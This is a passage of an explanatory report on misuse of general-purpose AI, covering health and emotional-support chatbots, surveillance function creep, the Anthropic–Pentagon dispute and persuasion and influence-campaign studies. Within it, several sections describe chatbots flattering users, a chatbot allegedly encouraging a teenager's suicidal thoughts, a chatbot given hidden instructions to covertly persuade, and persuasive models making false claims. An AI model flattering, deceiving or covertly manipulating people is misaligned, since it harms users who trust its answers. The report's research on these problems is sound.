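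In a structured test published in 2026, ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for medical questions, recommended waiting for an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours in more than half of the emergencies. In borderline cases, its advice also shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when the scenario mentioned friends or relatives who played down the symptoms. The figure for emergencies may not apply to ordinary use. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) partly repeated the test on newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. It compared the original format, which made the model choose one of four levels of urgency, with messages like those a patient might write, and concluded that the format affects how often models appear to fail.

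For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to share their ChatGPT histories, which contained 15,555 conversations about health. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated how safe the answers were. About one in five conversations contained at least one answer in the high-risk range. The rate was 33% to 48% for questions about symptoms or existing conditions, compared with 8% to 12% for general health questions.

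When the rater also saw what the user had revealed in earlier conversations, the share rated high-risk rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. For example, advice on fasting may be fine for most people but dangerous for someone with an ulcer. A rater who checked each answer on its own would miss this danger, and a user who doesn't know that the ulcer matters might miss it too.

The high-risk share rose with each generation of model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, then fell for GPT-5.2 in two of the four countries. The rise could have happened without the models getting worse. People may have brought harder or more personal questions to models they trusted more. Conversations may also have become longer, which would raise the share because the researchers scored each conversation by its worst answer. The ratings measure risk, not actual harm, and no doctor made them. Still, nothing in them suggests that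 better models had made this kind of use safe by early 2026.

It is also unclear how often people follow such advice. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* notes that studies of symptom checking mostly record people's stated intentions rather than their actions. In some experiments, people said they would follow a chatbot's advice less readily than a doctor's.

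### Emotional support

Many people also talk to chatbots about their feelings. Emotional wellbeing accounted for 17% of the health conversations that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected in Brazil and 2% of those in Nigeria. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With more than 700 million weekly users, that comes to over a million people a week.

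The best evidence that chatbots can improve mental health comes from one built for therapy. In a 2025 trial at Dartmouth College, 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder either used a chatbot called Therabot for four weeks or went on a waiting list. Among users with depression, symptoms fell by about half on average, considerably more than among people on the waiting list. This comparison favors the chatbot, since people on a waiting list get no treatment. The researchers had also trained Therabot on examples of good therapy, and staff monitored its messages. The trial is therefore weak evidence for general-purpose chatbots, which are the kind most people use.

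Those chatbots tend to agree with the user, which is a particular weakness here. misaligned bits' *Flatter Me* summarises a 2026 paper in *Science* by Myra Cheng and colleagues, who found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when users described deception or illegal conduct. Agreement can be what a lonely person needs, but it is dangerous for someone who believes that their family would be better off without them.

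Current models handle most obvious emergencies well. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found that the chatbots underestimated the urgency of only about 6% of psychiatric emergencies. Each test was a single message, though, while the best-known lawsuits involve conversations that lasted months.

In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbot characters. Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that his own "misuse" of the product had at least partly caused his death. It pointed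 to terms that barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and anyone from using it for self-harm.

The US state of Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, although licensed therapists can still use AI for tasks such as paperwork. The ban applies to those who offer or advertise therapy, so it probably doesn't stop anyone from confiding in a general-purpose chatbot whose maker never calls it a therapist. New York and California require companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users in certain circumstances that they are not talking to a person.

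### What companies disclaim and what they encourage

OpenAI's defence in the Raine case depends on treating its terms of use as the definition of ChatGPT's purpose. In those terms, as they stood in late 2025, OpenAI also told users not to rely on ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice. Yet when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI called the model its best yet for health questions. In January 2026 it introduced ChatGPT Health, which lets users connect their medical records, but said the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

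These statements don't strictly contradict each other, because a chatbot can help someone prepare for an appointment without replacing the doctor. But someone who connects their medical records and asks what a test result means will probably take the answer as advice about their own health, and the product seems designed for that question. Under the AI Act, promotional material helps define a system's intended purpose, so a disclaimer may not be enough to turn an advertised use into misuse by the customer. If so, many people who ask about their symptoms are using the product for its intended purpose but beyond its proven limits, and the company is much better placed than they are to know this.

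Riana Pfefferkorn notes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, an analysis for Stanford, that AI research tools for lawyers have also proved more fallible than their sellers claim. A lawyer who believed those claims is still responsible for the filing, but seems less careless than one who used a free chatbot and checked nothing.

General warnings are also not much help. A notice that AI can make mistakes appears beside every answer, right or wrong, so it doesn't help users decide which answers to check, and it is easy to ignore. A warning would be more useful if it appeared only when an answer was unusually doubtful, for example when a tool could not find a cited case in any database.

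### People with nobody else to ask

Many people who ask a chatbot for legal or medical help can't see a lawyer or doctor instead, although criticism of these uses often assumes they can. Pfefferkorn, quoted by Willison (2025), writes that most people in the United States can't afford a lawyer, so it is unsurprising that those who represent themselves turn to cheap AI tools. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella write that in poorer countries, where there are few doctors, a chatbot is more likely to replace professional care than to add to it. People also often ask chatbots about their health when clinics are closed. A chatbot that is wrong one time in five may still be better than a guess or a rumour, and telling people to consult a professional doesn't help when they can't reach one.

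This is a strong argument, but it holds only if the chatbot is better than what people would otherwise use. The Oxford study found no advantage over search engines and people's own judgment, though newer chatbots that interview the user may well have that advantage. People without a doctor have the most to gain from a chatbot, but they are also most at risk from its errors because they have nobody to catch a dangerous answer.

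People who represent themselves in court face a similar problem. In one of the earliest cases in Charlotin's database, a court in Maine dismissed the complaint of a man who had cited invented cases and ordered him to pay legal costs, although he had no professional duty to verify citations. According to i24NEWS's *Courtroom 'hallucinations'* (2026), a federal court in New York has ruled that conversations with chatbots are not privileged, meaning that the law doesn't protect them from disclosure as it protects talks with a lawyer. A person who assumes otherwise and tells a chatbot the weak points of their case may end up revealing them to the other side.

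The case for chatbots is strongest where a wrong answer can still be corrected. Someone can ask what a letter from a landlord means, or which questions to put to a nurse, and lose little if the answer is slightly wrong. But someone who asks whether to go to hospital with a sudden headache may not have time to correct a mistake.

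## Surveillance: systems and data turned to new purposes

A surveillance system can do harm even when it is accurate, by finding someone its buyers never meant to look for. Governments sometimes decide openly to monitor people. In other cases, a system's purpose changes gradually until police use it for something no elected body approved.

### How a purpose drifts

This drift is usually called function creep. In *The concept of function creep*, the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops (2021) defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system is properly meant to do. Roughly, each step looks like a bit more of the same, but the system ends up doing a different kind of thing. The change is contestable because people could reasonably have objected to it, and Koops argues that using the term is a way of calling for a debate about it.

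Suppose a town buys ten cameras that read licence plates, in order to catch car thieves. If each camera photographs 5,000 cars a day and the police keep the records for 30 days, they soon hold 1.5 million records, almost all of cars that nobody suspects of anything. A detective who wants to know where a witness or an immigrant has been can find out in seconds, at no extra cost. The council had to approve the purchase, but no rule requires the detective to get its approval before using the records for a new purpose. After a few years, the town has a system for tracking its residents' movements that the council might well have refused to buy.

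If the council had bought the cameras to track immigrants, someone would have proposed it, others would have voted for it, and opponents would know whom to blame. Tracking immigrants would then be the cameras' intended purpose, so it would not count as misuse here, however objectionable it might be. Function creep also involves deliberate acts, since the detective knows what the search is for, but nobody decides on the overall change of purpose.

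An essay for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, criticises definitions like Koops's for treating function creep as an exception. It argues that the ability to take on new functions is a core feature of these systems, so creep is how they normally work. If that is right, buyers can't claim that they didn't foresee new uses, and they should decide which ones to allow before installing any cameras.

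### Licence-plate readers and immigration

The best-documented recent case involves Flock Safety, a US company whose cameras record the plate, colour and make of passing cars. The company has over 40,000 cameras, according to the magazine Reason. *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows*, published by 404 Media in May 2025, reported that Flock mainly marketed the system to small towns for solving crimes such as carjackings and finding missing people. It revealed that local police were also searching the system on behalf of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants. ICE had no formal contract for the system at the time.

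ICE could rely on police departments, which can open their cameras to other departments across the country. Jay Stanley, an analyst at the ACLU, calls the result a "giant nationwide warrantless surveillance infrastructure". The main access rule, as Techdirt describes it, is that the camera software prompts officers for a reason, a case number or both. An audit log records what they type.

Researchers used a public records request to obtain the camera search log of the police department in Danville, Illinois. Because other departments could search Danville's cameras, the log included searches by police around the country. Reason magazine reports that more than 4,000 of the searches between June 2024 and early May 2025, about 12 a day, listed a reason related to immigration. Illinois law forbids using license plate data for immigration enforcement.

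Similar records later emerged from other cities. In Denver, the ACLU of Colorado counted more than 1,400 searches for ICE since June 2024. Atlanta's police said they had not helped any federal agency with immigration enforcement in 2025, but Atlanta Community Press Collective found in *Atlanta police searched license plate reader network for immigrants, records show* (2025) that investigators had searched thousands of cameras at least 15 times to track migrants. The police may have believed their denial, because an investigator can run a search without asking the chief.

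*Leaving the Door Wide Open* (University of Washington Center for Human Rights, 2025) reports that at least eight police agencies in Washington state shared their networks directly with the US Border Patrol at some point in 2025. This is harder to describe as drift, because someone at each agency had to turn the sharing on, though that person may not have considered how Border Patrol would use it.

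Counts from the logs probably miss many immigration searches, because an officer who types "investigation" leaves no sign of one. Some searches "for ICE" may have concerned smuggling or other serious crimes that local police would have pursued anyway, which would make the counts too high.

The reason box also did little to restrain officers. Techdirt reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, found more than 80 agencies whose officers had entered slurs or stereotypes about Romani people as search terms, often without mentioning a suspected crime. The software evidently accepted these entries. Somebody who requests and reads a log like this can find bad searches a year later, but the log doesn't prevent them.

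### What has changed since

Flock defends itself by saying that local agencies control their own data, according to Security Systems News' *Flock Safety defends local control as ICE reportedly uses ALPR data*. The company has also changed the system to comply with several states' laws. Some of these laws forbid using plate data for immigration or abortion enforcement, and others ban sending it out of the state. The changes probably make a difference in those states, because they restrict what an officer can search instead of relying on what the officer types.

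Limits on federal access to the data are less useful where local police work for ICE themselves. 404 Media's *Florida's Wildlife Cops Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE* describes officers who joined 287(g), a federal programme that lets local forces enforce immigration law. Stanley told 404 Media that the programme's expansion has made it "almost moot" whether federal agents can get the data. A town can truthfully promise its residents that ICE has no access even while its own police, or those of a neighbouring county, run searches for ICE.

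When a car passes a plate reader, software instantly compares the plate with "hotlists" of vehicles that police want to find. In June 2026, EFF reported that agencies across the country were using a hotlist that targets immigrants on behalf of ICE. That hotlist is part of a federal collection that also covers stolen cars and missing people. A department that turned on these comparisons to find stolen cars may therefore also be looking for immigrants, without any officer typing a search or giving a reason.

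More accurate cameras would not solve these problems. Suppose a plate reader misreads one plate in ten, and an upgrade cuts this to one in a hundred. The chance of spotting a wanted car as it passes rises from 90% to 99%. This helps the owner of a stolen car, but makes things worse for someone the police had no permission to track. Robert Dillon went to jail because a face search named the wrong man, and a more accurate search might have spared him. Greater accuracy would not help an immigrant whom ICE finds through a camera bought to catch car thieves, because the camera was already right. Even a careful validation study can show only that a system does its task well, not that anyone agreed to the task.

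### Cloud services and chatbots

Unlike a license plate reader, a general-purpose tool has no stated purpose. The limits on its use are mostly in the terms of use, and the provider often can't see whether customers comply.

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, with two Israeli partners, reported that an Israeli military surveillance agency was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store phone calls collected through broad or mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Nine days later, Microsoft (2025) replied that its standard terms prohibit such use, and hired a law firm to investigate.

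On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled a set of services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The review was still going on but had found preliminary evidence that supported the reporting, according to Dawn's *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025). *Microsoft Restricts Israel Defense Ministry’s Azure Access After Surveillance Report* (Crouse, 2025) quotes Smith as saying that the decision covered specified subscriptions, including particular storage and AI services.

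Smith also stated a principle, quoted in PC Gamer's *Microsoft blocks Israeli military from some services*: "we do not provide technology to facilitate mass surveillance of civilians." Microsoft could enforce this principle because the services ran on its own computers, and it deserves some credit for doing so against a government customer. But it opened the review only after journalists had publicly described the system. Cutting off a service also doesn't delete copies of the recordings that the customer keeps elsewhere.

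OpenAI's cases involve customers who were planning surveillance from the start, so they are not function creep. In February 2025 it banned several accounts whose users had asked ChatGPT for marketing copy and help debugging code. The users, probably operating from China, seemed to be working on a tool for monitoring social media (The Star, *OpenAI bans accounts appearing to work on a surveillance tool*, 2025). In October, OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) announced further bans on accounts that had used its models to plan surveillance and profile critics, and that were apparently linked to Chinese government entities.

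One of these users wanted promotional material and project plans for a "probe" that would search X, Facebook, Reddit, TikTok and other sites. According to Engadget's *OpenAI has disrupted (more) Chinese accounts using ChatGPT*, it would look for political, ethnic or religious content as its operator defined it. The work was supposedly for a government client, but OpenAI could not verify this. Neowin's *OpenAI caught Chinese accounts using ChatGPT for a social media surveillance project* adds that the accounts did not use OpenAI's models for the monitoring itself.

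The bans therefore took away a writing and coding assistant, but the surveillance tool may well exist anyway. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that the groups it disrupts increasingly seem to use several companies' models, so a group banned by one company may simply switch to another's.

### What language models change

Governments collected far more data than they could read long before chatbots existed. Police had to choose whose messages to look at, which gave people some protection in practice.

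Language models largely remove this limit. Suppose an agency holds ten million messages. A person who reads one every 30 seconds would need more than 40 years of full-time work to finish. A model that costs a tenth of a cent per message could read them all for $10,000. The agency can then search the messages for people to suspect, instead of needing a suspect before it starts reading.

Models can also link records that were harmless on their own. A license plate reader records a car near a protest, a data broker's file connects a phone on the same street to a home address, and a social media account mentions both the street and an employer. An analyst could already link these records for one person in a day or two. A model can attempt it for everyone at the protest, even when the records spell a name differently, and write a summary of each person.

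Older systems monitor social media by searching for keywords, which misses people who avoid the obvious words and catches people who are joking. An AI model can instead look for posts in many languages that match a description, such as "posts that express sympathy for the strikers". It will still make mistakes, which may put innocent people on a list. Using descriptions also makes function creep easier, because an operator can switch from looking for threats of violence to looking for criticism of the mayor by changing one sentence.

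Democracies are interested in these uses too. *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), a court brief by the ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology, both civil-liberties groups, cites press reports that the US Department of Homeland Security used an AI tool to analyse the social media of citizens and refugees, and that the State Department planned to use AI to revoke the visas of foreign students who appeared "pro-Hamas". These programmes look for similar things to the Chinese "probe", and any difference lies in who authorised them and what a court can do about them.

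### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The ACLU and CDT wrote their brief for a dispute over this kind of use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had supplied US defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. What happened before the dispute is mostly agreed, and the fullest account is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

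Anthropic's terms for the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, allowed many uses, including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but these limits were only contractual. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude, or alter or shut down a model once the department had it, so it had much less control than Microsoft had over Azure.

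In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two. It kept the ban on autonomous weapons mainly because it didn't think Claude could do the job reliably. On surveillance, it also had a broader worry that AI enables kinds of monitoring "that existing law was not written to address".

At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, and the company refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label designed to keep saboteurs out of government systems, and barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

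Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws, and the results conflict. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had no real basis for expecting sabotage. She accepted, however, that the department is free to choose another supplier. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reports that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, responded that Anthropic was still a designated risk.

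On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not to punish its speech. He also thought the security concern was reasonable. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users more than once. A dispute had also arisen over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad.

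The judges disagreed partly because the laws differ. The law before Lin covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, while the law before the appeals court uses the words "any person". The judges also saw the evidence differently. Lin noted that one set of refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention came from the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. She also found it undisputed that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the department before the designation that he had no objection to the operation. Judge Karen Henderson, who later dissented in the appeals court, said at the hearing that she saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

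For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work, according to Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely. The lawsuit is about how the government may treat a supplier that says no, so any ruling may leave the question of surveillance unresolved.

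### Is "lawful" enough?

Governments have a reasonable case for using these tools. A license plate reader can find a kidnapped child, and an intelligence agency that can't read what it has lawfully collected may miss a warning of an attack. Governments also argue that elected officials should decide how the tools are used. Todd Blanche of the Justice Department wrote that control of military operations belongs to "the Commander-in-Chief and Department of War, not a tech company", as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, adds that a military can't base its plans on a vital supplier that reserves control over lawful uses.

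The argument about elected officials is fairly strong, because Anthropic is unelected and could later permit the surveillance it now forbids in return for a better contract. A vague limit also gives the supplier some power to interpret it. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call them in real time for an exception, which seems impractical during an urgent operation.

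But it is an argument for letting voters and legislatures decide, and in cases of function creep they haven't. The Pentagon says that it has no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans and that this is already illegal. If so, a contract that forbids it would seem to restrict the department little. But some such surveillance may be legal. ACLU and CDT argue that no US statute stops agencies from buying data about Americans that they would otherwise need a warrant or court order to get, and they cite a report that the military has bought location data from ordinary phone apps. On that view, an agency could buy location data on millions of people and analyze it with a model while staying within "all lawful uses".

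Legislatures could close this gap. Until they do, the limits depend largely on suppliers, and one supplier's refusal has limited effect. At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors and that none of them had ever raised these concerns.

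## Deception and manipulation with general-purpose models

A model that can read ten million messages for a surveillance agency can also write that many. Charities and campaigners can use it to persuade people openly, while propagandists and fraudsters use it to mislead. The wording may be identical in both cases, so the output alone often doesn't reveal the misuse.

### The same words for different ends

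Persuasion means changing what people believe or do by communicating with them. Deception means trying to make them believe something false, whether about the subject or about who is speaking and why. Manipulation means influencing people by exploiting a weakness in their judgment, such as fear or loneliness, instead of giving them good reasons. A salesman who tells a nervous customer only about recent burglaries can manipulate her without saying anything untrue. People disagree about where persuasion ends and manipulation begins. This matters legally because the EU's AI Act bans some manipulative systems.

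A chatbot's moving appeal on behalf of flood victims is ordinary fundraising if the charity exists and fraud if it doesn't. A chatbot that refused to write such appeals would turn away honest fundraisers along with the fraudsters. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) had four leading models argue for immigration or against the minimum wage, and the models complied in every conversation. Both are normal positions in a democracy, so a refusal would have been odd.

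Whether persuasion is a misuse therefore depends mostly on the user's intent and the context. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines covert influence operations as deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics "without revealing the true identity or intentions of the actors". A government is running such an operation if it posts an article under the names of a hundred invented citizens, but not if it publishes the same article under its own name.

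*DeliberationBench* (2026) compares how people's views change after they talk to a model with how views changed in Deliberative Polls, in which members of the public discuss the same proposals with one another. A close match would suggest that the model influences people much as informed discussion does. It wouldn't prove that the model was honest, because a false claim can move people in the same direction as a true one.

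### What AI changes

AI mainly makes propaganda and fraud cheaper, but it also removes some warning signs, such as clumsy language. The Russian operators in OpenAI's report told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clue to their nationality. Their campaign promoted a website whose articles came from elsewhere. One article called Germany's "traffic-light coalition" the "Svetofor coalition", using the word for a traffic light in Russian and several related languages.

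A model can also answer objections and write a different message for each reader, whereas a leaflet has to suit a whole district. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* that a conversation with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A human canvasser can also tailor a message and answer objections, but only with one voter at a time.

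### How far a conversation moves people

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, had 820 people in the United States debate either another participant or GPT-4 for ten minutes on questions such as whether the penny should stay in circulation. In some debates, the opponent received basic facts about the participant they faced, including age, education and political affiliation.

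People who debated GPT-4 when it had these facts had 81.7% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's view than people who debated a human. If 30% of people moved after debating a human, about 44% would move after debating GPT-4. Without the facts, the odds were only 21% higher with GPT-4, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. This suggests that personal data makes a model more persuasive, but the experiment had too few debates, about 150 per condition, to measure the difference precisely.

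Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with a model, which lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved people by nearly 12 points compared with a control group. Using participants' personal information added less than half a point on average, and never more than one. After a month, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

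The most effective instruction was to provide plenty of facts and evidence. It moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive, while some techniques borrowed from psychology did worse than the plain instruction. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of several replies would persuade best. Using it raised a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with an earlier version of GPT-4o. Someone with modest resources could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without depending on a large company that might refuse or ban them.

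In a follow-up, several of the same researchers compared newer models with people who persuade professionally or in competitions. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recorded 18,978 text conversations and offered the best human persuaders prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Average shift in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
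|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come largely from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about speeches, phone calls or doorstep conversations, where a machine can't deliver five times as many words as a person.

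In a separate test, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Conversations with the AI raised donations by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. This is an honest use of the same skill, and it shows that the effect extends beyond survey answers.

The effects faded, however. In a follow-up five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first.

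### More claims, fewer of them true

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also used a language model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims that the models had made. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. 81% of the claims were accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive generally made them less accurate. For the March version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when its instructions emphasised facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions.

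The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move people by 15.9 points. Conversations using this combination contained about 22 checkable claims, and 30% of these were inaccurate, which is six or seven per conversation, compared with about one in an average conversation.

The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it produced more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model pushed to produce a lot of evidence may make false claims because it runs out of good evidence. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found almost no relationship between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether the listener felt lied to (a correlation of 0.05).

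A campaigner who sets up a chatbot to argue for a cause they believe in, and never checks its claims, can mislead thousands of people without meaning to. This is inadvertent misuse, because the campaigner is relying on the model beyond its proven limits. They are unlikely to discover the problem from the audience's reaction.

### From the laboratory to an election

Participants in these experiments had agreed to discuss politics for pay, whereas ordinary voters can close the chat or never start one. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people mostly choose their own topics.

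Researchers built a general chatbot and gave 3,160 registered voters from three US states four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version with hidden instructions to argue against the participant's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The rest used the ordinary version, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

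The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's views vary), compared with 0.36 for the one open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about payments of $1,500 a month, the covert persuasion shifted answers by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21. In trials where chatbots tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories, the average effect was 0.45 standard deviations.

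The covert version had a small effect partly because the subject seldom came up. Four in ten people with that version never encountered it, even though the researchers chose a topic related to jobs and money and later added economic news and suggested questions. But the covert version delivered at least one argument to about half of its users who completed the final survey. If those people had changed their views as much as people did in the open conversation, the average effect would have been about 0.18, five times what Velez and colleagues found. The arguments must therefore have been weaker. They were also shorter, with a median of 54 words naming basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

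The comparison somewhat favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, whereas some of the covert arguments were weeks old. The covert instructions were also deliberately restrained, and a company willing to retrain its model might achieve more. But it would risk being caught, since even with the restrained instructions, participants rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

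A rough calculation shows how a large effect in an experiment can become a small one in an election. Suppose 2% of voters have a long political conversation with a persuasive chatbot a month before the vote, the chatbot moves each of them by 12 points, and 40% of the effect lasts until the vote. Average opinion then shifts by about 0.1 points (0.02 × 12 × 0.4). That might matter in a very close race, especially if the other side has no chatbot. The 2% may be too high, since Velez and colleagues cite figures showing that elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections.

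### The Reddit experiment

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award it a "delta". According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, researchers at the University of Zurich had AI accounts post 1,783 comments there over about four months. Neither the users nor the moderators knew about the experiment while it was running. The researchers told the moderators afterwards, and the moderators made it public in April 2025.

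The university described the researchers' wider project as an investigation of whether AI could reduce polarisation in political discussion (Ho, 2025). 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* found that some of the accounts had posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some replies, the researchers first used another model to guess the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from old posts. They also falsely told the models that the users had given informed consent, according to iAfrica.

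In their email to the moderators, quoted in eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*, the researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but argued that the topic was important enough to justify it. They had a methodological reason for secrecy, because people who know there are bots in a discussion will look for them. In a draft of the results, the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, and no user seems to have suggested that AI might have written them. But the forum attracts people who ask to have their minds changed, so it is a poor guide to how anyone else would react.

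Velez and colleagues later studied hidden persuasion with participants who had consented and knew they might see persuasive material. This probably made the participants more alert, but the study shows that researchers can investigate the question without experimenting on people who haven't consented. The Zurich experiment was deliberate misuse despite its good aim, because it deceived readers into giving weight to the survivor's experience, which had never happened.

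The university's ethics committee had warned that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its advice was not binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the principal investigator received a warning. The researchers decided not to publish the results.

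### Campaigns that few people notice

Most of the evidence on real influence campaigns comes from the companies whose models the campaigns use. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The operators included governments, state media and private firms that run campaigns for paying clients.

Anthropic and OpenAI measure reach with the six-category Breakout Scale. Category One means the material stayed within one community on one platform, and higher categories mean it spread further.

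| Operation | What it produced | Reach | Rated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A French advertising agency's network of about 70 fake news sites | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | Category Two | Anthropic |
| A commercial election platform aimed at Malaysia | About 1,000 fake accounts and a fake news site | Category Two | Anthropic |
| A supposed think tank promoted from Russia | Posts advertising a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia | Low end of Category Three | OpenAI |
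| A Russian-run operation in the Central African Republic | Daily material for a local radio station | Category Four | Anthropic |

The French network sometimes rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences, but most of its articles attracted little visible interest. The radio operation reached more people because it had a station to broadcast on. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans China-linked ChatGPT accounts that amplified US data center electricity price* describes a failure similar to the French network's. Accounts posing as Americans posted comics blaming data centres for high electricity bills and drew almost no genuine response.

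These cases support the view that distribution, not content, limits influence campaigns. Writing was seldom the hard part. Velez and colleagues similarly found that persuasion depends on first reaching people.

However, the campaigns may be stronger than they appear in the company reports. Anthropic often catches operations while their operators are still building them, which partly explains the small audiences. Without outside research, it can't track material after it leaves Claude, and it chose its cases because they were notable, not typical. The Breakout Scale measures how far material spreads, not whether anyone believed it.

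Companies see even less of an operation when the people behind it run models on their own computers. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) describes a campaign against critics of the Chinese Communist Party that seems to have involved hundreds of people, thousands of fake accounts and locally run AI models. OpenAI learned of it only because someone tied to Chinese law enforcement used ChatGPT to polish reports about the work.

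### Why fraud is different

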